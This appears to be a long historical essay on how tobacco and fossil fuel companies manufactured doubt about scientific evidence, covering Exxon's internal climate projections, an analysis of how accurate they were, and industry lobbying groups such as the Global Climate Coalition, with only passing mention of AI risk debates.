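# How the fossil fuel industry used doubt and delay against climate risk arguments, and which tactics recur in AI

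## The companies, the policies they faced and the tobacco precedent

Fossil fuel companies have resisted climate policy since the late 1980s, when governments first discussed limits on greenhouse gases. Coal, oil and gas producers, the electric utilities that burn these fuels and the trade associations that lobby for both at first disputed the science. Most later accepted it and argued for slower, cheaper or voluntary action. Historians know this record unusually well because lawsuits, leaks and archives have made many internal papers public. It has drawn new interest in the past few years, as researchers and some governments press artificial intelligence (AI) companies to accept limits because of catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control. Some critics think the oil companies' methods are being used again, though Kayser-Bril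 (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks AI executives do the opposite and exaggerate distant dangers.

### Fuel that must stay in the ground

Much of the carbon dioxide that a power station emits today will still be in the air a century from now, so the eventual warming depends mainly on the total that people have ever emitted and very little on when they emitted it. Any limit on temperature therefore implies a limit on that total, which climate scientists call a carbon budget. Companies and governments already own far more fossil fuel than they could burn within that budget.

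In 2021, Dan Welsby and three colleagues estimated in the journal *Nature* how much fossil fuel must stay in the ground to limit warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. According to Harvey (2021), in *Abandoning 60% of global oil might limit warming to 1.5 C*, they found that an even chance of meeting that limit requires leaving 60% of the world's oil and natural gas and 90% of its coal unextracted until 2050. In his university's announcement, *Limiting fossil fuel extraction to keep global warming below 1.5° C target* (2021), Welsby said these estimates were probably too low, because they give only an even chance of success and because nobody knows how widely technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air will spread. He thought the cuts were entirely feasible if governments kept their promises. *Unextractable fossil fuels in a 1.5°C world* (2021), a summary from the British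 energy research centre UKERC, traces the question to a 2015 study by McGlade and Ekins, which used the looser limit of 2°C.

A stranded asset is property that loses its value before its owner has recovered the investment, because a law, a competitor or a fall in demand shortens its useful life. The main example is fuel that nobody may burn, but pipelines, refineries and coal-fired power stations can become stranded too. If a utility spends $2 billion on a plant that needs thirty years of sales to pay for itself, and a law closes the plant after fifteen, the utility loses half the income it expected. Shareholders lose money much sooner, because a share price reflects the income investors expect in the future. A credible law passed today immediately lowers the value of a company that expected to sell oil until 2045.

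The losses fall on fairly few owners. Governments hold most of the world's oil reserves through national companies such as Saudi Aramco, so the large private companies would bear only part of the losses, but each one's share easily justifies a permanent lobbying staff. The gains from a cooler climate go to billions of people, many not yet born, and hardly any of them gains enough to hire a lobbyist. The European Environment Agency made a similar point about tobacco, arguing that industry could be expected to do most of the sponsoring, publishing and criticising of research because that work is expensive. An incumbent is an established company or industry whose present business would lose from a proposed limit. Climate negotiators were asking incumbents for costly restraint, which means giving up profitable activity, by law or by choice, to reduce a danger.

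### The incumbents and four decisions

The most important private oil companies in this history are Exxon and Mobil, which merged as ExxonMobil in 1999; Chevron, also American; BP of Britain; Shell, which was Anglo-Dutch for most of the period; and Total of France, now TotalEnergies. Coal producers such as Peabody had more to fear from a carbon price than any of them, because a coal plant releases about twice as much carbon dioxide as a gas plant for the same electricity. Utilities that ran on coal, such as Southern Company, shared the coal producers' interest. An oil company that also sells gas can even gain when coal declines, which is one reason fossil fuel companies and utilities did not always want the same thing.

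The companies did much of their joint work through trade associations, above all the American Petroleum Institute (API), which sets technical standards for the US oil and gas industry and also lobbies for it. Members of a trade association can fund a position without having to defend it under their own names. Many of the same firms supported the Global Climate Coalition, a lobbying alliance of the 1990s.

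These are the decisions they tried to influence:

- June 1992, Rio de Janeiro. Governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change and agreed to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. They accepted no binding cuts.
- December 1997, Kyoto. Industrial countries agreed to binding targets that averaged about 5% below their 1990 emissions, for the years 2008 to 2012. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol and never ratified it.
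- June 2009, Washington. The House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212. Under cap and trade, a government sets a ceiling on total emissions, issues permits up to that ceiling and lets companies buy and sell them. The Senate never voted on the bill.
- December 2015, Paris. Nearly every government agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Each chooses its own target and pays no penalty for missing it.

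The Kyoto Protocol and the 2009 bill would have put a legal limit on American emissions. The 1992 and 2015 agreements were easier for companies to accept because they let each government decide how much to cut.

### The cigarette makers' plan of 1953

The best-documented case of an industry resisting costly restraint is the earlier one of tobacco. Americans smoked about 49 cigarettes per person in 1900 and more than 3,000 in 1950, and lung cancer, once rare, rose some decades later. Doctors suspected a link early on, but a surgeon who noticed that nearly all his cancer patients smoked had no comparison group and could not rule out another cause. *Written Direct*, the medical historian Allan Brandt's testimony for the US government in a later suit against the industry, describes how researchers solved this problem. In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published a comparison of 684 lung cancer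 patients with a control group. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill ran a similar study in Britain and set out the criteria an association must meet to be considered causal. In December 1953 Wynder reported that painting tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice gave them tumours.

That same month Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, called the heads of the other major companies to the Plaza Hotel in New York. All but Liggett attended the meeting on 14 December. The group had not met since 1939, when a conviction for price fixing made meetings look unwise. The executives wanted publicity. PBS's *A Council of War* quotes a memo by their public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, in which they ask for a campaign that is "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature".

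John Hill, who ran Hill & Knowlton, advised the companies to sponsor research, because simply calling the harm unproven might look self-interested. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and announced it in January 1954 in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in 448 newspapers. Hill & Knowlton executives wrote the text, in which the companies called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". The committee's executive director also came from Hill & Knowlton and had no scientific background. Its first chairman, Timothy Hartnett, had just retired as president of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. The committee did fund science, mostly on the basic mechanisms of cancer, but Brandt judged this work distant from, if not irrelevant to, the question of whether smoking was dangerous.

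The committee supported an argument about proof. Hahn had already told the public that nobody had proved smoking contributed to lung cancer, and by the strictest standard of proof he could keep saying so for years. The evidentiary threshold is the amount of proof of harm that people demand before they accept a regulation. An industry that can keep raising this threshold can avoid regulation without winning the scientific argument.

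In February 1953, ten months before the Plaza meeting, R.J. Reynolds scientist Claude Teague concluded in an internal review that clinical studies tended to confirm the relationship between heavy smoking and lung cancer. His colleague Alan Rodgman isolated a potent carcinogen from Camel smoke in 1956 and wrote that the company needed a way to remove such compounds. The day after the Plaza meeting, Hartnett listed "how to handle significantly negative research results, if, as, and when they develop" among the hardest problems ahead.

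The most famous of the internal papers is a 1969 presentation from Brown & Williamson's files, which SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* places in context. The presentation contains the line "Doubt is our product" and describes doubt as the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and as a means of establishing a controversy. One objective in the same group of papers was to expose attacks on the cigarette as attacks on American free enterprise. Manufactured doubt has since become the usual name for deliberately exaggerating scientific uncertainty to prevent or postpone regulation.

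The Justice Department sued the companies for racketeering in 1999, and Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in August 2006. CNN's *Judge rules against Big Tobacco* (2006) reported that she dated the conspiracy to the Plaza meeting and found that the companies had deceived the public for more than fifty years. Philip Morris and its parent, Altria, responded that neither the law nor the trial evidence supported much of the decision, and that cigarette marketing had changed profoundly. An appeals court upheld most of her findings in 2009. In *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2016), a later opinion in the suit from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Kessler recalled making over 4,000 findings of fact.

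Brandt and Judge Kessler disagreed about when scientists reached a consensus that smoking caused lung cancer. Brandt placed it in the 1950s. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but that consensus came only with the Surgeon General's report of 1964. She still held that the companies' denials in the 1950s were false, because their own documents recognised the link. On her reasoning, an industry can manufacture doubt about a question that science has not yet settled if it denies the danger in public while accepting it in private.

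### *Merchants of Doubt*

The historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway connected this story to climate change in their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*. They argued that a handful of scientists took part in disputes over smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming, and each time worked to "keep the controversy alive" long after specialists had agreed. Their clearest example is Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Seitz helped R.J. Reynolds distribute money for medical research from the late 1970s. In 1984 he founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a Washington think tank, with two other physicists, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg. The institute first worked on missile defence, began disputing climate science at the end of the decade and took money from the fossil fuel industry. Oreskes and Conway described the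 founders as committed Cold Warriors who saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism, and did not think money was their only motive.

*You are right. I am ALARMED* (Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin, 2020), a paper on detecting climate misinformation by computer, summarises the broader claim that tobacco lobbyists and opponents of climate action shared tactics. Both attacked individual researchers, their methods and the standards of the science.

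The movement of people is well documented, but it does not establish that oil companies learned their methods from cigarette companies. Some of that movement was towards tobacco. In 1954 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee hired Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda of the National Institute of Dental Research’s 1971 National Caries Program*. *The sugar industry’s efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* credits the sugar industry with inventing many of the methods. Hill & Knowlton already had oil companies among its clients when the cigarette makers hired it, according to a passage from Brandt's book *The Cigarette Century* on History News Network. Incumbents in similar trouble would also probably arrive at similar arguments independently.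 A resemblance between two industries is therefore a reason to look for documents showing that one learned from the other, but is weak evidence of this by itself.

### Telling denial and delay from sincere disagreement

Denial means claiming that the planet is not warming, that people are not the cause, or that the effects are harmless. Delay means accepting the problem but arguing for little action, later action or action by others. Bhatia and colleagues give examples of both from organisations that oppose climate action. "We are entering another ice age" is denial. "Renewable energy is way too expensive" is an argument for delay, but an honest engineer could have made it in 1990, so a person who sincerely disagrees may use the same words as a paid campaign.

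Motive distinguishes them, and de Camargo (2026) makes it central in *Social Studies of Science and denialism*. He adopts a definition of denialism as the motivated, systematic use of rhetoric to create an impression of legitimate debate where a reasoned consensus exists. He concedes that intentions are hard to establish and that a conflict of interest does not automatically disqualify research. But he thinks detailed evidence can settle the question of intent in particular cases, and the tobacco papers show where such evidence might be found.

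The most important evidence is what a company knew internally. If its scientists have told management that a danger is real, management cannot plausibly claim ignorance when it tells the public otherwise. But a single researcher's memo is weaker evidence than it looks, because large firms employ people who disagree. A prosecutor or historian has to show that the warning reached the people who approved the public statements, and that it was not just one of several competing views within the company.

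Funding is easier to trace but proves less. It shows who had an interest and who had a channel for promoting it, but someone who takes industry money may have held the same opinion without it, as the Marshall Institute's founders perhaps did. The terms of the funding are more revealing, such as whether the sponsor chooses the director, picks the questions or can suppress the results. By this standard, the cigarette companies' committee was far from independent, since a public relations man ran it and industry lawyers oversaw it from the start.

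Conduct that contradicts public statements is the best evidence against delay arguments in particular, because it can show that a company did not believe in its own alternative. Proof that the company understood the science does not refute its claim that a tax is too expensive or that voluntary measures will be enough. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress in reducing commercially driven health harms* cites a 1989 planning document for a major British-based cigarette company, which shows that tobacco companies knew voluntary agreements did not work. They promoted them anyway, to head off mandatory rules and keep their access to governments.

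The cigarette companies argued in Kessler's court that the pledges in the Frank Statement were not false when they made them, and that their public statements were opinions held in good faith. The U.S. Department of Justice answered that this was factually untrue on both causation and addiction. It could say so because it had the files. Hill's papers had been in a Wisconsin archive since 1964 but were closed to researchers until 1989. For the first decades of the campaign, outside observers had little besides the public statements, and on that evidence a fair-minded person might well have given the companies the benefit of the doubt.

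## What the companies knew about warming

The oil industry's internal climate documents stayed private for about as long as the cigarette makers' files did. In 2015 journalists published memos showing that Exxon scientists had warned their managers about global warming since 1977, and historians have since traced warnings to the industry back to the 1950s. People still argue about how good the scientists' forecasts were and when a scientist's warning counts as company knowledge, but few now dispute what the documents contain.

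### Warnings from outside, 1959 to 1968

In November 1959, oil executives gathered at Columbia University in New York for "Energy and Man", a symposium marking the hundredth birthday of the American oil industry. Edward Teller, the physicist who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, warned them that carbon dioxide from their fuels would warm the planet, perhaps enough to "melt the ice cap and submerge New York". The historian Benjamin Franta found a transcript at a museum in Delaware, as he recounts in The Conversation's *What Big Oil knew about climate change, in its own words*. The researcher Geoffrey Supran quoted Teller's line about New York to the Senate Budget Committee in 2024.

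Teller thought a 10% rise in carbon dioxide would melt enough ice to submerge New York. The concentration has since risen by more than a third without submerging the city, so he was right about the direction of the change but probably badly wrong about its scale, even allowing for how slowly ice sheets melt. He also championed nuclear power, and an oil executive could easily have taken the speech for a sales pitch.

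In 1954 scientists at the California Institute of Technology privately told the American Petroleum Institute (API) that fossil fuels were probably raising the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. In 1965 the White House published an assessment that warned of global warming, and the API's president, Frank Ikard, reported its findings to members at their annual meeting. In 1968 Elmer Robinson and R.C. Robbins of the Stanford Research Institute, whom the API had hired, wrote that significant temperature changes were "almost certain to occur by the year 2000" and that the damage could be severe. According to Inside Climate News' *CO2’s Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry’s Radar*, they thought carbon dioxide deserved as much concern as smog and soot. They recommended that the industry develop ways to control it.

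By 1968, competent people had warned the API about the danger several times. Its members still had some excuse for not believing them. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020) that scientists in the 1970s thought the world had been cooling for the previous few decades.

### Exxon's own research

In July 1977 the Exxon scientist James Black briefed the company's top executives, the Management Committee, on the greenhouse effect. He showed them a graph that the climate scientist J. Murray Mitchell Jr. had published four months earlier. It showed that carbon dioxide would push the Earth into a "super-interglacial", hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years.

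Exxon then began its own research. It measured carbon dioxide aboard one of its supertankers and, in the early 1980s, started to build climate models with university scientists. DeSmog's *In Their Own Words* (2021) describes company reports from the late 1970s that contain the words "There is no doubt" about the growing problem of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Exxon could be sure of the buildup because instruments could measure it, but it needed models to estimate the future warming, which nobody could yet measure.

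An internal Exxon assessment from October 1979 went further than most government reports of its day. It predicted rising seas, ice-free Arctic summers, less habitable tropics and drought in the American Southwest by the middle of the twenty-first century. According to the assessment, avoiding this would require the world to leave more than 80% of recoverable fossil fuels in the ground, never use coal or shale oil extensively, and start replacing fossil fuels on a significant scale by the 1990s. Exxon therefore had a rough account of the stranded asset problem 36 years before McGlade and Ekins published theirs.

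### Laurmann's briefing and *Two Energy Futures*

In 1979, the API set up an industry task force on carbon dioxide and climate and gave its members a background paper. The paper predicted that fossil fuels would warm the planet, but that natural variability would hide the effect until around 2000. *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming* (Franta, 2021) covers the history of the task force, which Franta calls secret.

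In February 1980 John Laurmann, an engineer at Stanford University, gave the task force a long briefing. The audience included people from the API, Exxon, Texaco (now part of Chevron) and Standard Oil of Ohio (now part of BP). One of his slides set out what would happen if fossil fuel production kept growing as it was:

- 1°C of warming by 2005: "barely noticeable"
- 2.5°C by 2038: "major economic consequences", with large differences between regions
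- 5°C by 2067: "globally catastrophic effects"

Laurmann warned that 2.5°C of warming could stop world economic growth. He also said that replacing fossil fuels would probably take decades, so governments and companies would have to start promptly. The date he predicted for the first degree of warming was only slightly early. His two later dates now look much too early, partly because fuel use has grown more slowly than he assumed.

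Six months after the briefing, the API published a policy booklet, *Two Energy Futures: A National Choice for the 80s*. In it, the API acknowledged that burning fossil fuels releases carbon dioxide and that "some scientists" expected this to raise temperatures worldwide. It added that other scientists were "more sanguine", but named only the astronomer Carl Sagan, who supposedly saw a cooling effect that would counteract the warming.

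Franta traced this claim to a 1979 article in *Science* by Sagan, Owen Toon and James Pollack. They estimated that people had cooled the planet by about 1°C over thousands of years by clearing forests and spreading deserts, because bare ground reflects more sunlight. Another 1°C of cooling might follow by 2100, but only if people turned nearly all of the Earth's surface into desert, salt flats or cleared land. Even this would offset only part of the warming from fossil fuels. In his book *Cosmos*, also from 1980, Sagan himself warned that a rise of even one or two degrees could be catastrophic.

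The API also cited the World Coal Study, which fossil fuel companies supported. Its director, the MIT business professor Carroll Wilson, wanted the world to triple its coal production by 2000. The API quoted the study's conclusion that existing knowledge about carbon dioxide did not justify delaying the expansion of coal, and presented this as consistent with the World Climate Conference of 1979. But the conference had declared it urgently necessary to foresee and prevent harmful man-made changes in climate. As an oil association, the API had a reason to promote coal, because companies were planning to make synthetic fuel from it. Wilson lobbied President Carter for a tripling by 1990, but settled for a doubling when he heard that tripling was unrealistic. The G7 governments adopted his recommendation the same year.

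Historians usually date organised disinformation about climate to 1989. Some writers and industry representatives have used that date to argue that companies bear little responsibility for the lack of climate policy in the 1980s. Franta thinks the booklet disproves this argument. He has a strong case that it misreported Sagan, since anyone can compare the two texts, but a weaker one about what the API's writers knew. The minutes show that the task force heard Laurmann, but Franta does not identify who wrote the booklet or show that they had seen the minutes. They may have relied on the source they cited, a careless magazine summary of Sagan's article. I am less inclined to excuse them because the API did not correct the error and its own task force had heard the briefing.

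Franta discloses that he has served as a consulting expert in climate lawsuits and that the Center for Climate Integrity, which supports such suits, helped fund the research.

### Shell, Total, coal and the utilities

Shell's best-known document is *The Greenhouse Effect*, a confidential 1988 report by an internal working group, which the Dutch journalist Jelmer Mommers made public in 2018. The group warned that by the time anyone could detect global warming, it might be too late for effective countermeasures. It estimated that Shell's own products accounted for about 4% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. A company that accepted this analysis could not consistently ask governments to wait for proof in the temperature record, because by then it might be too late to act effectively.

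*Early warnings and emerging accountability* (Bonneuil, Choquet and Franta, 2021), the main study of the French company Total, draws on archives and interviews. It found that Total personnel received warnings of potentially catastrophic warming by 1971, when the company's magazine published an article on the subject, and became more fully informed in the 1980s. By the end of that decade, Total was promoting doubt about the science. It publicly accepted the science in the late 1990s but still promoted delay or policies that did little to restrict fossil fuels.

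The record for coal and electricity is much thinner. In 1966 the head of a coal research organisation wrote in a mining trade journal that rising carbon dioxide might melt the polar ice caps and flood coastal cities. Researchers have found awareness of warming at electric utilities, and at the car makers General Motors and Ford, by the 1970s. This evidence shows that the information had reached people in these industries, but not how many executives read it or took it seriously. None of these industries has left a public collection of climate forecasts as large as Exxon's.

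### How accurate Exxon's projections were

By the early 2020s, historians had closely read the text of Exxon's documents, but nobody had systematically checked the numbers. *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Science*, 2023) was the first study to do so. Supran told the Harvard Gazette (2023) that nobody had previously been able to quantify what an oil company knew.

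They collected 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed publications from 1982 to 2014, then looked for every one that forecast both future temperature and the carbon dioxide or other influences behind it. Twelve qualified: seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five peer-reviewed papers from 1985 to 2003. These contained 16 separate projections, because some gave high, low and central scenarios. Exxon scientists produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic co-authors, and took the other four from other people's work. All the models were simple ones that track the heat entering and leaving the Earth.

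Supran and colleagues converted the old graphs into numbers and compared each projection with the average of five temperature records. Each comparison ran from the projection's publication to 2019, or to the projection's final year if that came earlier. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% margin of error for the difference between them included zero.

A plain comparison of temperatures over time can be unfair to a climate model. A scientist who understands the physics perfectly will still predict too much warming if he expects people to burn more coal than they do. Supran and colleagues therefore also used a method from Hausfather and colleagues, which relates warming to radiative forcing, the change in the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses, in watts per square metre. Where an old document gave only carbon dioxide concentrations,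 they worked out the forcing as follows:

Forcing = 5.35 × ln(later concentration ÷ starting concentration)

A doubling gives 5.35 × 0.693, or about 3.7 watts per square metre. They then calculated how much warming each model implied for a doubling:

Implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

If the model's figure is close to the observed one, the modeller understood how strongly the climate responds, even if they guessed future emissions badly.

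Their last measure was a skill score, which forecasters use to compare a prediction with a naive guess. Hargreaves (2010), in *Skill and uncertainty in climate models*, had already used this kind of analysis to show that an early climate forecast had skill. Here the naive guess is that temperature will not change at all. Supran and colleagues describe the score in words, as a comparison of the two root-mean-square errors. The usual formula is:

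Skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of assuming no change)

On a scale where a perfect forecast scores 100% and assuming no change scores zero, an Exxon projection from 1982 scored 82%. The world warmed by about 0.18°C per decade from 1982 to 2019. Assuming no change would have missed all of that warming, while Exxon's projection missed by about 18% of it, or 0.03°C per decade, which adds up to roughly 0.12°C over 37 years. The NASA scientist James Hansen's central projection of 1988 overshot the observed warming by about 54%, which gives a score of 46% by the same arithmetic, close to the 48% that Hausfather and colleagues published.

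The results of Supran and colleagues, with the scores that Hausfather and colleagues had found for academic and government models, were:

| | Temperature over time | Temperature against forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Exxon projections consistent with observations | 10 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| The same, counting scenarios from one graph or table together | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Average skill, all 16 projections | 67% | 67% |
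| Average skill, models by Exxon scientists | 72% | 75% |
| Average skill, 18 academic and government projections | 69% | 69% |

Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on how one counts. The average predicted warming was 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C for the independent models.

These scores are easier to achieve than they look. Because the world did warm, any forecast of some warming scores above zero unless it predicts more than twice the real amount, and a score of 67% means a typical miss of about a third. Wide error bars also make the consistency test easier to pass. The 1982 projection had no error bars and narrowly failed, despite scoring 82%. The 16 projections are also not independent, because seven of them come from the same modelling work in 1985. The oldest, from 1977, predicted too much warming and did worse than assuming no change. Exxon's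 scientists did about as well as academic modellers, and this comparison is more informative than the scores alone because Hausfather and colleagues had judged the academic models by the same rules.

Supran and colleagues also checked when Exxon scientists expected human-caused warming to stand out from natural variation. Across eleven documents from 1979 to 1985, the median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect. Several of the Exxon documents gave no year, so the researchers inferred one from the wording.

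"Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections" also derives a carbon budget from five Exxon studies dated 1982 to 2005. To keep warming to 2°C, or carbon dioxide below 550 parts per million, the world could emit between 251 and 716 billion tonnes of carbon from 2015 to 2100. That range is very wide, but it includes a modern estimate of 442 to 651 billion. At recent rates of around 10 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels, the world would reach the lower limit in about 25 years and the upper one in about 70. An investor would have wanted to know about either limit, but the paper found no sign that ExxonMobil told investors or the public.

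### From the scientists' projections to the company's knowledge

As with the tobacco papers, the warning may not have reached the people in charge, and others in the company may have disagreed with it.

At Exxon, the research clearly reached management. Black briefed the Management Committee in person. The 1982 projection appeared in a briefing that Exxon's research arm marked as proprietary and circulated widely to management, and a manager showed the projection again at an internal conference in 1984. It came from the Corporate Planning Department, whose job was to forecast the conditions in which Exxon would do business. Exxon scientists also discussed carbon dioxide at a meeting in August 1982, and the archive's description lists Exxon Public Affairs among the participants. I find this the most telling detail because public affairs staff write what a company tells the public.

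Supran and colleagues found no instance of company scientists suggesting that human-caused warming would not happen. The company's projections had an uncertainty of about 21% either way, close to the 16% in independent projections, and their range excluded zero warming. After 2015, ExxonMobil would have benefited greatly from any sceptical memo still in its files.

An executive in 1982 had the forecast but could not have known that it would prove accurate by 2019. Exxon's own scientists did not expect to see the effect until about 2000, so for some years an executive could honestly have told the public that nobody had yet observed it, but not that science gave no reason to expect it. "Exxon knew" is true in the sense that its managers had about the same information as the best academic scientists, including, by 1982, a respectable forecast from their own planners. The phrase is misleading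 if it suggests that they were certain of the outcome. The forecasts in this study are not evidence of what Mobil's managers had read before the merger, so the claim applies to Exxon alone.

### ExxonMobil's reply

ExxonMobil has maintained since 2015 that journalists and activists picked out statements by individual employees to suggest that the company had reached firm conclusions decades ago, when the science was still developing. It also argues that it did not hide its findings, since its scientists published dozens of peer-reviewed papers and contributed to the work of the IPCC. When the *Science* study appeared, a spokesman repeated that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions.

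Supran and colleagues answer the concern about selection by saying that they used every publicly available internal document on global warming they knew of, including those ExxonMobil had put online, and every peer-reviewed paper on the subject that the company had disclosed. They also analysed all the projections they found, including the poor one from 1977. In a press release on the German science news service idw, Supran called the result a nail in the coffin of ExxonMobil's claim that its critics had accused it unjustly. That slightly overstates the case, because nobody outside the company has seen all its files, and the public ones are largely those that journalists found or ExxonMobil chose to release. But only the company could show that the sample is unrepresentative, and it would need to produce contrary forecasts to do so.

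Oreskes was once a paid consultant to Sher Edling, a law firm that has filed complaints against ExxonMobil, and she and Supran have given free advice to groups involved in climate lawsuits. They disclose these interests and have posted their data and code, so ExxonMobil's scientists can repeat the calculation.

ExxonMobil is right that its scientists published openly. The projection with the highest score, 99%, appeared in a 1985 US Department of Energy volume, and one of the four borrowed projections comes from a 2001 IPCC summary. This is a good defence against the charge that Exxon kept its climate science secret, although the 1982 briefing was plainly not meant for outsiders. But it doesn't show that the company was ignorant, and Supran and colleagues use the same published papers to show that it knew about warming. They criticise ExxonMobil because its executives and advertisements told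 the general public something different.

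## How doubt was produced, funded and spread

By 1989 Exxon's managers had about a decade of research from their own scientists, who expected carbon dioxide to warm the planet. Over the next fifteen years Mobil, and then the merged ExxonMobil, bought space in the *New York Times* to tell readers that the science was too uncertain to act on. Companies and trade associations followed a fairly regular sequence to produce this kind of doubt. They chose a question scientists had not settled, exaggerated its importance and found people with credentials to talk about it. They then paid organisations to spread the message and cited the resulting controversy as a reason to wait. Few of these steps require a lie, so each can look harmless by itself.

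### Enlarging a real uncertainty

Climate science had plenty of open questions that the industry could emphasize. A 1982 Exxon briefing stated that there was no unambiguous evidence that the Earth was warming, and also gave a best estimate of 1.3 to 3.1°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both statements were reasonable, but someone who read only the first would have badly misjudged what Exxon's scientists expected.

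*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) traces how Exxon came to tell the public mainly about the uncertainty in climate science. In 1980 Exxon wrote a communications plan for "opinion leaders who are not scientists", with help from outside public relations advisers. By 1988–89 the plan was to "extend the science" and "emphasize the uncertainty" in conclusions about the greenhouse effect. Extending the science could describe an honest research programme, but the decision to emphasise uncertainty is harder to excuse because Exxon made it before knowing what further research would find.

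True statements can also spread doubt. *Changing Weather*, AccuWeather's report for the Global Climate Coalition, told readers that the climate had changed drastically long before humans existed, and that local media now quickly report extreme weather from distant places. It listed the greenhouse effect as the latest of many theories of climate change, after volcanoes and meteorite showers. The history is correct, but it is little evidence about the cause of the present warming, just as forest fires before humans existed do not show that nobody commits arson.

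Other exaggerations of the uncertainty were wrong. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran an advertisement called "Unsettled Science" with a graph of past sea temperatures from the Sargasso Sea, part of the western North Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer who had reconstructed those temperatures, called the advertisement's use of them "very misleading", because temperatures in one part of the ocean cannot represent the whole planet's. A 1996 advertisement claimed that particles from burning fuel offset the warming from greenhouse gases. Exxon's scientists had found that argument unconvincing in 1985, and the IPCC had rejected it by 1995.

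### Finding scientists to speak

The coal industry learned by trial and error that having scientists deliver its message worked better than advertising. In 1991 the Western Fuels Association, a coal supply cooperative, sponsored a campaign under the name Information Council on the Environment. This was a front group, an organisation that appears independent although an industry funds or directs it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Climate Deception Dossiers* (2015) calls it a sham. In one of the campaign's radio spots, the broadcaster Rush Limbaugh wrongly told listeners that Minneapolis had become colder.

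Western Fuels ended the campaign after six months. Ivan Brandon, the public relations executive in charge, called the advertisements "more of a sledgehammer than a subtle effect", according to an article on the Global Policy Forum's website. The sponsors decided to concentrate on what "our contrarian scientists" were saying. They funded *World Climate Report*, a biweekly edited by the climatologist Patrick Michaels, and spent $250,000 on a video, *The Greening of Planet Earth*. The Global Climate Coalition sent the video to more than 1,000 American journalists.

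Mobil used scientists similarly in a 1993 advertisement, "Apocalypse no". It quoted the climatologist Robert Balling, who thought a greenhouse disaster "most improbable", and the physicist S. Fred Singer, who thought modest warming might be beneficial. Singer was already well known for disputing the evidence that the ozone layer was thinning. Newspaper readers saw two scientists with relevant titles and could not easily find out how many of their colleagues disagreed.

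Companies also paid for research. *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) lists two articles that ExxonMobil, the API and a Koch family foundation jointly funded. The first, from 2005, disputed that carbon dioxide was the main cause of Arctic warming, and the second, from 2007, called it premature to predict the extinction of polar bears. Wei-Hock Soon, a researcher at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics who worked on both, received more than $1.2 million from fossil fuel interests over about a decade. Soon denied that money had ever motivated his research, and he may well have believed what he wrote. A sponsor can spread doubt without changing a researcher's views, by finding someone who sincerely dissents and helping that person reach a much larger audience.

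### The Global Climate Coalition and its primer

The Global Climate Coalition was the largest industry group in climate politics from 1989 until it disbanded around 2001. Its members came from oil, coal, electricity, car making and other industries. The Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition Denial and Delay* (2019) describes the coalition as most strident in its early years, when it commonly denied that people were changing the climate and promoted fringe theories.

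In 1995 Lenny Bernstein of Mobil, co-chair of the coalition's science committee, drafted a primer on climate science for members. He wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect and for the potential impact of human emissions "is well established and cannot be denied". Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* reproduces the text, which became public through lawsuits over car emissions. Bernstein also reviewed the main contrarian theories, including the work of Michaels and the MIT meteorologist Richard Lindzen, and found no convincing arguments against the conventional account. The committee removed this section before publishing the primer, according to the Climate Investigations Center's *The Voice of Industry*.

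Bernstein also stressed the remaining uncertainties in the same draft. In July 2001, by then a consultant, he wrote *Critical Issues in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Third Assessment Report* for the API, with one chapter on whether the IPCC knew enough to assess climate change. He seems to have thought both that climate scientists overstated their confidence and that the contrarians were wrong. Members could read only the first of these views in the published primer.

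William O'Keefe, who had helped lead the coalition, told the *New York Times* in 2009 that its leaders had not known of any gap between their public campaign and their advisers' views, and that they had thought the uncertainty justified caution. Nobody has published evidence that O'Keefe read the draft, so the draft does not prove that he knowingly misled anyone. But the science committee's members knew what they had deleted, and they worked for the companies that paid for the campaign.

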